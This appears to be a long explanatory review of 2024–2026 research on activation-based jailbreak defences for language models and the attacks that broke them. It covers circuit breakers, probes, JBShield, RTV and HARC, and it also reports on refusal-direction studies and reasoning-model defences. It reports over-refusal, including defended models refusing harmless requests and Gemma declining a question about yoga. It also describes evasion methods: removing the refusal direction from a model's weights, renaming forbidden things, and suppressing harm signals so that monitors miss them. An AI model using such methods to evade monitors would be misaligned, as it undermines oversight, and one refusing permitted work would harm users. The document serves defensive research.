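These attacks were built to defeat the model's refusals, and the main experiments included none designed to get past the inserted check as well, so the near-perfect scores are closer to a static test than to a worst case. An attacker with white-box access could search for a prompt that produces both a harmful answer and a low probe score, much as Carlini and Wagner did with image detectors in 2017. On an open model, the attacker could switch the check off, so Zhang and colleagues recommend the check for models that a company runs on its own servers.

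## 2024 to 2026: defences that act on a model's internal activations

Several defences since 2024, such as the probe in Any-Depth Alignment, have used a model's activations instead of its text. An attacker can present a harmful request in many forms, such as a story, a cipher or a long conversation, but the model still has to produce a harmful answer. These defences rest on the hope that the model's internal state is much the same each time, so that a developer could act on that state and worry less about the prompt.

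Three of the researchers behind GCG took up this idea. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote that the internal state behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". If so, a developer would need examples of harmful answers, which are easier to list than all the prompts that might produce them. The researchers wanted to make the harmful state unusable, whereas refusal training leaves it intact.

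The plan works only if a model has few ways to represent a harmful answer internally. If it has many, an attacker can look for one that the developer has not guarded.

### Circuit breakers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of activations, which can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. Circuit breakers retrain the model so that the arrow for harmful text points in a useless direction:

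1. The developer collects harmful answers, along with examples of behaviour the model should keep, such as ordinary conversations. For a model that already refuses well, these examples include refusals.
2. The developer freezes one copy of the model and trains a second copy by adjusting a small set of added weights.
3. On harmful text, training turns the second copy's activations away from the direction they have in the frozen copy.
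4. On the other text, training keeps the two copies' activations as close as possible.

A model that refuses well rarely enters the internal state that produces harmful answers, so the developer has few instances of that state to use in the third step. Zou and colleagues solved this by removing users' requests from the harmful examples, leaving only the answers. Like a prefilling attack, this puts the model in the middle of an answer that it would have refused to start.

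In simplified notation, training minimises

loss = a × max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) + b × ‖g_new − g_old‖

where h stands for activations on harmful text and g for activations on the text to preserve. "Old" refers to the frozen copy and "new" to the one in training. The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If h_old is (3, 4), for example, the cosine is 1 for an unchanged arrow, 0.96 for (4, 3) and 0 for (4, −3). The maximum with zero means that training stops pushing once the arrows are at right angles. The second term is the distance between the two copies' activations on harmless text, so it penalises any change there. The weight a falls by half during training, while b rises from zero until the two are equal.

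The first term does not train the model to refuse. When the model starts a harmful answer, its later layers receive activations that no longer help it continue, and the text often turns into gibberish. In one example, the activations changed direction while the model was processing a prefilled opening, before it had written anything.

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using requests and attacks from the HarmBench benchmark and some attacks of their own. They also tested R2D2, the version of Mistral trained against GCG. The table gives some of the attack success rates.

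| Attack | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

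R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG but much worse against PAIR and prefilling. Circuit breakers helped against every attack in the table, although the training had included none of them. With circuit breakers, Mistral's score on a test of conversation fell only from 7.60 to 7.53, while R2D2 scored 6.00. The researchers also built Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combined circuit breakers with related methods. In their tests, no attack that used ordinary text succeeded against it.

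In another experiment in the same paper, circuit breakers trained on one category of harm, such as cybercrime, protected best against that category and often less well against others. Developers therefore still had to anticipate which kinds of harm to train against, even though they did not have to anticipate specific attacks.

The defence also blocked some harmless requests. On a sample of real conversations, Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reported a rise from 4% to 38.5% on harmless prompts from a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. The sample of real conversations better reflects the average user's experience, while the benchmark better reflects that of someone who asks about a sensitive subject for a good reason.

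### Latent adversarial training and probes

R2D2 was expensive to train because its makers had to keep searching for new GCG suffixes. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, skipped the search for text and attacked the activations directly. For each harmful request, a program finds a small change to the activations, δ, that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible. The developer then trains the model to refuse despite the change:

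- the attacker chooses δ to minimise loss(harmful answer | activations + δ), with the size of δ limited
- the developer chooses weights to minimise loss(refusal | activations + δ)

One change to the activations might have the same effect as many different prompts, so the researchers hoped this training would also protect against attacks they had not seen.

On Llama 3 8B, the full method reduced the success rate of prefilling from 49% to 7% and of GCG from 20% to 1%. Part of this reduction came from the method's additional refusal training, which on its own reduced the rates to 14% and 4% but made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. On Llama 2, the full method used about 36 times fewer computing hours than R2D2 and resisted most attacks at least as well. The researchers tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and they jailbroke the hardened Llama 3 by hand with an innocent-sounding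 cover story.

Zou and colleagues also compared circuit breakers with a probe, which leaves the model unchanged. The probe read the activations at every token of a reply and replaced the reply with a refusal if any token looked harmful. They set it to refuse about as many real conversations as the circuit-breaker model did. Across five tests, the better of two probes cut the average attack success rate on Mistral from 81% to 14%, compared with 11% for circuit breakers. On Llama 3, it cut the rate from 33% to 7%, compared with 3%. The researchers acknowledged that the attacker in these tests did not know about the probe, and wrote that adversarial attacks can generally defeat probes easily. AI companies later used probes in their products, together with other filters.

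### A stronger version of the same attack

Before its first layer, a model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An ordinary attacker can only choose tokens, but someone running the model can change the embeddings freely. Zou and colleagues used this attack to approximate the worst case. After they added circuit breakers to the models, it succeeded on 15.7% of requests with Mistral and 9.6% with Llama 3.

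Schwinn and Geisler (2024) doubted these low figures in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, because attackers with this kind of unlimited freedom had always succeeded in other fields. They changed how the search started and how it updated the embeddings, which raised the success rates to 57% and 52%. They then collected 20 answers to each request as the search progressed and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. The rates reached 100% on both models without any tuning of these changes.

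Part of the final increase came from giving the attacker 20 chances. The attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so this result doesn't show whether the defence made ordinary jailbreaks harder. Both teams considered this attacker unrealistically strong for a closed model. The result does show that the original test used a weak attack to estimate the worst case, a common mistake among makers of image defences. Circuit breakers failed again in October 2025, when researchers re-tested twelve published defences.

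### People against the defended models

Zou and colleagues had focused on single-message conversations. The multi-turn attack Crescendo had come out two months before their paper, but researchers still tested most defences only against automated single-message attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired people to attack defences through longer conversations.

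The testers were experienced, and most had probed at least three leading models before release. They could chat with the model and choose among three levels of randomness, but they could not see its weights or write the start of its replies. They worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. For each request, one tester had 30 minutes to get a full answer. If the model gave only a partial answer, a second tester started again without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked each apparent success, and if the reviewer rejected it, another tester tried. A success counted only if GPT-4o also classified the final answer as harmful, which removed some that people had accepted.

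The four defences were circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, Cygnet and DeRTa, which trains a model to refuse partway through a reply as well as at the start. All four protected versions of Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on every defence except Cygnet, for which they quoted its developers' results.

| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | People |
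|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

Against two of the defences, people succeeded more than 70% of the time, while each automated attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Cygnet also looked safer than plain circuit breakers in the automated tests, but people jailbroke it more often. About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one message.

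The testers' comments suggest why circuit breakers failed. Several testers found that particular words made the model produce gibberish, so they used other names for the forbidden things. Renaming should have made little difference if the defence responded to the meaning of a harmful answer. These comments are impressions from an optional survey, and nobody measured how often renaming worked.

Li and colleagues also tested a model altered by an earlier technique that scrambles activations to remove dangerous knowledge of biology. Zou and colleagues had built on that technique to design circuit breakers. The testers had no time limit for each question and spent 240 hours in total. They recovered answers to a larger share of the 43 questions than all six automated attacks combined, a difference of 26 percentage points.

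The researchers warn against comparing people and programs directly. People could use several messages, while some automated attacks had access to the model's weights. Up to three people worked on each request, and human testing cost far more. The results still show that low scores against those six programs were a poor guide to what a skilled person could do through a chat window.

### The case for imperfect defences

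A defence can be useful even if an expert can break it. In the human study, professional testers took an average of 13 to 17 minutes per successful attack, depending on the defence. A casual user is more likely to paste in a prompt that somebody else wrote. Circuit breakers reduced the success rate of such prompts on Mistral from 77% to 7%.

Probes also did well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey, Serrano and colleagues trained probes on harmless text and plain harmful requests, then tested them on a range of established jailbreaks. The better kinds of probe usually caught at least 90% of the jailbreaks while flagging 1% of harmless text. A company could combine a probe with a retrained model, so an attacker would have to get past both.

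The human study could not measure how much these defences slowed down a skilled attacker, because it did not include the original Llama 3 for comparison. One tester thought that latent adversarial training made the model only slightly harder to break than the original, while another ranked it among the most challenging. The defences also made the models less useful to honest users. One tester complained that circuit breakers ruined legitimate requests on any subject close to a forbidden one, and another would not have wanted to use any of the defended models.

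Bailey and colleagues showed that a model can behave harmfully without producing the activations that a monitor looks for, so an attacker who knows about the monitor may be able to evade it. The original hope for monitors rested on the assumption that harmful behaviour would always produce those activations.

### JBShield

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) blamed the failure of earlier defences on "an insufficient understanding of jailbreak mechanisms". This is the common explanation, and their work is a good test of it because they studied the mechanism before designing their defence.

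Researchers compared a model's activations on harmless prompts, plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. They called the main direction separating harmless prompts from plain harmful requests the toxic concept, and the main direction separating plain harmful requests from jailbreaks the jailbreak concept. To interpret each direction, they looked for the words most closely associated with it. The toxic concept often matched words such as "caution" and "warning", while the jailbreak concept often matched "sure" or "yes".

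They concluded that a model still recognises the harm in a jailbreak, but that a second signal pushes it towards compliance. Kwon's later work on prefilling also found a strong harm signal in a model that complied. But the word lists give this conclusion uneven support. In the examples from Mistral, the supposed toxic concept matched "sure" for one attack and mostly meaningless fragments for another.

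JBShield flags a prompt if

toxic score ≥ toxic threshold **and** jailbreak score ≥ jailbreak threshold

where each score is the cosine between the prompt's own direction and the stored one. Both conditions have a purpose. The model can refuse a plain harmful request without help, and a harmless role-play prompt may resemble a jailbreak without being toxic. When JBShield detects a jailbreak, it strengthens the toxic concept in the model's activations and weakens the jailbreak concept, so that the model writes its own safe answer.

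Across five open models and nine attacks, JBShield's detector was right 95% of the time on average, and the full defence reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. JBShield needed only 30 examples of each attack to set its directions and thresholds. But the examples and the test prompts came from the same nine attacks, so these results mainly measure how well it detects attacks of which it was given examples. In the paper's own tests, modified versions of GCG designed to weaken one concept and strengthen the other never succeeded on Llama 3 8B.

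### The attack on JBShield and a rebuilt defence

In May 2026, Derya and Sunar noted in *Revisiting JBShield* that the JBShield paper did not describe those modified attacks in detail and that no code for them was public. They designed their own attacks, in which the attacker could see the weights of Llama 3 8B and everything about the defence, including its thresholds, but could only add a suffix to the request.

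JBShield flags a prompt only if its toxic score and its jailbreak score are both high, so an attacker needs to lower only one. When Derya and Sunar searched for suffixes that only suppressed the model's refusal, the detector caught nearly all of them, and at most 6% succeeded. They then made the search lower the toxic score as well. In the most successful of their main tests, every suffix kept a high jailbreak score but fell below the toxic threshold, and 53% succeeded against the detector. Against the part of JBShield that changes activations, 31% succeeded.

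These rates cover only the 88 of 100 requests for which the search found a suffix, so the attack worked on about 47 requests against the detector and about 27 against the other part. After JBShield was recalibrated with 10 to 50 examples, the success rate against the detector was still between 44% and 64%.

The jailbreak signal that Zhang and colleagues had identified remained active throughout the new attack, so the break does not show that they misunderstood the jailbreaks they had studied. But the attacks they analysed did not try to hide the toxic signal, and an attacker could evade their rule by hiding it. Testing the defence against such an attacker would have revealed the gap without any new theory of how jailbreaks work.

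In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) identified the layers where jailbreaks and harmless prompts differed most, then made the model skip them. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, this blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

Derya and Sunar also proposed a replacement for JBShield, called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction, a pattern that other researchers had linked to refusing. It takes this measurement at three layers and for the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. RTV then checks whether those numbers resemble the ones for ordinary harmless prompts or for plain harmful requests:

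score = min(distance from harmless prompts, distance from harmful requests)

The distance accounts for how much ordinary prompts vary. If we ignore correlations between the 15 numbers, a difference of 0.3 counts as 3 for a number that typically varies by 0.1, but as 1 for a number that typically varies by 0.3. RTV flags prompts that are far from both groups, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks. It doesn't flag harmful requests in plain words, so the model has to refuse those itself.

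At a false positive rate of 5%, RTV detected all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had made to attack JBShield. At 1%, it detected 81% of them. The researchers then attacked RTV itself, again with full knowledge of the model and the defence. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. Suppressing refusal tended to make the 15 numbers less like those of a harmless prompt, which conflicted with the attacker's other aim of avoiding detection.

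The 7% comes from the best attack they tried, which was limited to 600 search steps per request, and another team might find a better one. They tested only one model. RTV also caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR, the 2023 attack that rewrites requests in ordinary language, so an attacker might not need a new method. JBShield caught 77% of the PAIR prompts.

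## 2024 to 2026: what researchers found inside jailbroken models

Circuit breakers and JBShield relied on assumptions about how a model represents harm and refusal. From 2024, researchers tested such assumptions by measuring activations during jailbreaks and changing them to see whether the reply changed. Most of these studies used small open models.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the tokens that separate the user's message from the reply. At each layer and token position, they calculated

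r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

This gave many candidate directions per model. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions, and called it the refusal direction. To remove it from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that points along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r rescaled to a length of 1. To add it, they used x′ = x + r.

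Suppose each activation has only two numbers. If the harmful mean is (4, 5) and the harmless mean is (1, 1), then r is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with the activation (5, 5) has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along r̂. Subtracting 7r̂, or (4.2, 5.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6). A harmless request at (2, 1) has a component of 2, and subtracting 2r̂ also leaves (0.8, −0.6), so later layers could no longer distinguish the two requests. Adding r to the harmless request moves it to (5, 5), the harmful request's original activation. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so removing one direction leaves most other information about a prompt intact.

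The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. After the researchers removed the direction at every layer, the models mostly complied. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, but it consistently lowered their scores on TruthfulQA, a test that includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes.

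Anyone with a model's weights can permanently remove the refusal direction, for less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. After this edit, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% of HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 23% with its standard one, which suggested that refusals did not depend on that direction alone.

Arditi and colleagues also used the refusal direction to study a GCG-style suffix on Qwen 1.8B. They added the suffix to 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused, and compared it with random suffixes of the same length. The refusal direction stayed strong with the random suffixes, but fell to about the level seen for harmless requests with the adversarial suffix.

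They traced part of this drop to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful request, but when the suffix was present they attended mainly to the suffix. This would explain how a string of nonsense can work even though the request is still in the prompt, but the experiment covered only one suffix and one model. The researchers acknowledged that they did not know what the direction meant, and that it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

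### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a gradient search instead of averages to look for directions that made a model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed, with little effect on its other answers. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions, and any positive mixture of the directions in a set also affected refusal. The effect became less reliable as the sets grew.

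Perpendicular directions can still influence each other. When the researchers removed one direction in the early layers, another weakened in later layers. They therefore adopted a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions approximately met this test, although each new one had less control over refusal. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together produced more harmful answers than removing the direction found by Arditi and colleagues' method.

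An attacker can suppress at least one of these directions through the prompt. Wollschläger and colleagues used GCG to search for suffixes that suppressed one of the independent directions, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. A defender who protected only the original refusal direction could miss such an attack. But the researchers searched for every direction using the same example answers, so they may not represent fully distinct mechanisms.

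*Recoverable but Unused* (2026) found a similar gap with altered spelling. On Llama 3.2 3B, removing the refusal direction found with English prompts eliminated 22% to 30% of refusals in English but at most 2% in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. Removing the direction found with Arabic prompts eliminated 51% of refusals in English, so a direction can still work on inputs unlike those used to find it. These figures count the loss of refusal phrases, which did not always lead to a full harmful answer.

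### Harm without refusal

Kwon's prefilling study found a strong harm signal in models that complied. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, had already found evidence in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 that harm and refusal were separate signals, clearest at different tokens. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's message, clustered by whether the model would refuse.

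The researchers then tested whether the two signals had different effects. They asked the model whether each of a set of harmless instructions could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Pushing the activations along the harm direction tended to change the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

A reader commenting on the researchers' LessWrong post pointed out that a model that answers "No" has not declined to answer, so the refusal direction had failed to produce a true refusal. The researchers replied that the direction seems mainly to trigger words of refusal, and that its effect depends on the context. This fits the finding that refusal training mostly changed the first few words of a reply.

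Jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal in these models, but some left the harm signal strong. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) had found instead that successful jailbreaks significantly lowered the harm signal in most of the models it examined. The two studies may have measured different things. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* checked its harm direction by showing that adding it caused refusals, but Zhao and colleagues found that adding either direction can cause them. The jailbreaks may also differ in which signal they weaken.

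### Different attacks, different signals

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks share a common internal cause. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained probes on the models' activations at the end of each prompt to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed. On attack methods included in the training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on every model and more than 80% on three, compared with 50% for guessing.

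The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the one left out. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, which had no specific safety training. So the patterns that predicted success for some attacks often failed to predict it for another. The researchers note that a common feature may still exist in a form their probes could not detect.

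This seems to conflict with Bailey and colleagues' finding that probes caught most jailbreaks that were not in their training data. But Bailey and colleagues trained their probes to recognise harmful requests, while Kirch and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether the model would comply. Many attacks could share a harm signal even if each one gets past refusal in a different way.

A probe can also detect a pattern that isn't what makes a jailbreak work. Kadali and Papalexakis could separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts even in base models, which had no refusal training to overcome. To test for this, Kirch and colleagues used their probes to guide changes to the activations. These changes raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers, and probes that could represent curved boundaries generally had more effect than probes limited to a single direction.

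In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared both signals across three successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. They used DAN as the persona attack, PAIR as the rewriting attack, and CodeAttack, which hides a request inside a programming task. The table describes the signals in a late layer.

| Input | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the harmful answer |
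|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong | Both strong |
| DAN | Strong | Suppressed | Both strong |
| PAIR | Lower than for harmless prompts | Active | Both strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weaker than for the other attacks |

These results provide some of the internal evidence that was missing for the two causes Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. With DAN, the model's activations represent the request as harmful but the refusal signal is weak, as one would expect if the persona's instructions compete with the training to refuse. A CodeAttack prompt produces activations much like those for a harmless prompt, which would be expected if refusal training had not covered harmful requests in code.

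PAIR is harder to explain because its prompts activated the refusal direction and the model still complied. The strength of that direction alone therefore cannot have determined the outcome. The pattern was also weaker on Qwen 2.5 7B, where both DAN and PAIR left moderate to high levels of both signals. These measurements identify signals that accompanied successful jailbreaks but do not establish that those signals caused them.

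For DAN and PAIR, both signals were strong once the model was writing the harmful answer, but the model usually kept writing. This helps explain why the probe in Any-Depth Alignment worked better on a reply than on a disguised prompt. The probe could use evidence that appeared too late to make the model refuse by itself.

### Taking role-play apart

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, followed the harm signal through a role-play prompt in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3. They put harmful requests from two benchmarks into four fictional or professional settings, and paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. The models refused 41% to 99% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. In the role-play settings, the average refusal rate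 was at most about 10%.

To measure the harm signal, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. They compared this difference with and without role-play, using a score of 1 if it was equally strong in its original direction and 0 if nothing remained in that direction. On one benchmark, they could compare successful and unsuccessful role-play in three of the models:

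| Where the researchers measured | Role-play removed the refusal | Role-play did not remove the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the request | 0.75–0.80 | – |
| Tokens that introduce the reply | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while reading them, but little of that distinction remained by the start of the reply. In every model except Gemma, the plain prompts had a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, which could explain some of the change. Gemma showed the same pattern even though its prompts didn't differ in this way.

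The researchers then changed the activations just before the reply. When they added back the part of the difference that role-play had removed, the models refused up to 100% of the harmful requests, depending on the setting. When they removed the corresponding signal from plain harmful requests, up to 97% of these requests no longer led to a refusal. These maximum figures are probably too high because the researchers used the same requests to find the directions and to test them.

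They divided each prompt into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer, then tried all eight combinations to see which part of the role-play mattered. Without the persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by an average of 38 percentage points, while adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 54 points. Adding the persona to both raised it by only another 12 points. The scenario and the closing instructions each had a larger effect when the other was present, so a defence that looked for only one part could miss much of the effect.

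In further experiments on Llama, the researchers tested requests they had not used when choosing their methods. They replaced the output of three attention heads with the output those heads gave when the scenario was absent. This cut harmful compliance by 56 points, while replacing random groups of heads did not have a comparable effect. The researchers suspected that the three heads distinguished between acting out a scenario and analysing it, but the effect also changed when they merely reworded the instruction to analyse, so they did not establish what the heads did.

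The researchers restored refusal by shifting the activations to counter the scenario, but this also raised refusals of harmless requests by 34 points in Llama and 87 points in Gemma. A defence that used this method directly would therefore block many legitimate uses of role-play. The researchers also created the harmless requests themselves, and nobody checked them independently, although removing two defective pairs barely changed the results.

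### HARC as a defence

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a direct attempt to turn these findings into a defence. Chua and colleagues reasoned that if harm and refusal signals can come apart, training should make them appear together. They fine-tuned a model so that both signals were strong on harmful requests and weak on harmless ones. For a harmful request, the main part of the training loss is

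max(0, m − harm score) + max(0, m − refusal score)

where each score is the cosine between the activations and the relevant direction, and the margin m is 0.5. A DAN-like prompt with a harm score of 0.6 and a refusal score of 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training pushes up only the refusal signal. The method applies the same loss to the first 32 tokens of a reply, in case the harm signal appears only there. It also includes ordinary refusal training and a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests.

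The table compares HARC with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The PAP attack rewrites a request using persuasion, and the DeepInception attack places it inside nested fiction. The attack columns show a judge's average harmfulness rating, rescaled to a range of 0 to 1, so 0.29 does not mean that 29% of the attacks succeeded. The last column gives the false positive rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

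| Model | PAIR | PAP | DeepInception | CodeAttack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 10.9% |
| Refusal training only | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 23.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 11.3% |
| HARC | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 3.5% |
| HARC with preference training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 10.0% |

HARC's clearest advantage was refusing fewer harmless prompts. Refusal training with the same data did about as well against PAIR, but more than doubled the rate at which the model refused harmless prompts. HARC also preserved the model's average score on general tests. Adding preference training, which rewards safe answers over unsafe ones, made HARC much stronger on Llama but worse overall on Qwen 2.5 7B, where the average across the four attacks rose from 0.13 to 0.26.

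Chua and colleagues tested versions with different parts of the training removed to see whether the two signals contributed to these results. On Llama, ordinary refusal training with the penalty for changing harmless answers gave an average of 0.23 against PAIR, PAP and CodeAttack. Adding the loss based on the two signals cut this to 0.12, which is good evidence that the signals improved the defence. But applying the loss to both the prompt and the reply worked no better against these attacks than applying it to the prompt alone, so the experiment does not support every part of the reasoning behind HARC.

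HARC helped least against CodeAttack, as its designers expected from their measurements. Its loss can strengthen a harm signal that is already present, but CodeAttack prompts produce little of that signal. With HARC, CodeAttack still scored 0.24 on Llama 3.1 70B, while the other three attacks scored below 0.01. The designers suggest including disguised requests when calculating the directions, but defenders would again have to anticipate the disguises.

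None of the jailbreak tests was adaptive, because the prompts came from existing collections and weren't designed to evade HARC. This includes the PAIR prompts, although PAIR normally revises its prompts in response to the target model. Chua and colleagues write that adaptive tests are necessary before anyone makes strong claims about using HARC in practice. Derya and Sunar had already broken JBShield by suppressing its harm signal, so an attacker had an obvious approach to try against HARC.

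### Which failures the findings explain

These studies help explain why many prompts can defeat refusal training even when the harmful request remains readable. A suffix can draw attention away from the request, and a role-play can weaken the harm signal before the reply starts. Filters for improbable text did not make refusal less dependent on these signals. The findings also suggest why a monitor for a single harm signal misses some harmful requests. Some rewritten and code-based requests weaken that signal even when no attacker is trying to evade the monitor.

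These findings don't explain why earlier defences were tested weakly, as circuit breakers were in their original test. Testing HARC against an adaptive attacker would not have required knowing any more about the model's internal workings.

The studies also mostly examined single prompts, so they are less informative about attacks spread over many messages or attempts. Crescendo may weaken the same signals over a conversation, but measurements of a persona prompt can't establish that. Even if a model's harm signal were perfect and always triggered refusal, it would not stop a decomposition attack made up of harmless questions.

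## 2025 to 2026: reasoning models as defenders, targets and attackers

Most of the models discussed so far answer as soon as they have read the prompt. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it hoped that these steps would also make jailbreaks harder. The model could use them to work out what a user was asking for in a disguised request, then check the request against a written policy.

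### Training a model on the written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method that Melody Guan and colleagues developed for o1. They blamed jailbreaks partly on two features of earlier models. The models had to answer immediately, and they had to infer the rules from labelled examples because developers had not trained them on the rules themselves. The new method has four steps:

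1. The developer trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The developer puts the relevant safety policy in the system prompt, and the model reasons about the policy before answering a request. A second model, which can also see the policy, filters out poor results.
3. The developer removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The model learns to recall the policy without being shown it.
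4. In further training, a reward model with access to the policy scores new answers.

In OpenAI's example, a user wanted an untraceable way to take payments for a website, to avoid being found by the police. The user encoded the request in a letter-substitution cipher and told o1 not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the request, compared it with the policy and refused. This should help with mismatched generalisation, because decoding turns an unfamiliar input into plain English, which refusal training has covered.

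OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o and was also more willing to answer harmless requests. But Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the test used jailbreaks designed for models that did not reason about a policy. He expected people to develop new ones aimed at o1's chain of thought.

### Does more thinking help?

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned to test whether more reasoning makes a model safer. They did not train the models against any of the attacks.

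Many of their tests had a clear right answer. In one set, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage, where the attacker could write anything to cause a wrong answer. Longer many-shot prompts worked better, but at any fixed length, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The researchers also planted instructions in web pages, and enough reasoning cut the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. These tests resemble prompt injection more than jailbreaking, and ignoring a marked passage may be easier than judging an ambiguous request.

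More reasoning also helped against 35 known jailbreaks, which the researchers combined with 60 harmful requests. For each request, they scored only the worst tenth of the replies, so the score is closer to the worst case than an average over all the jailbreaks would be.

Forty people then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. The researchers also tried successful prompts from each level at the others.

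| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

People needed about twice as many attempts to succeed at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. If the attempts were independent, the chance of success per attempt fell from about 9% to 4%.

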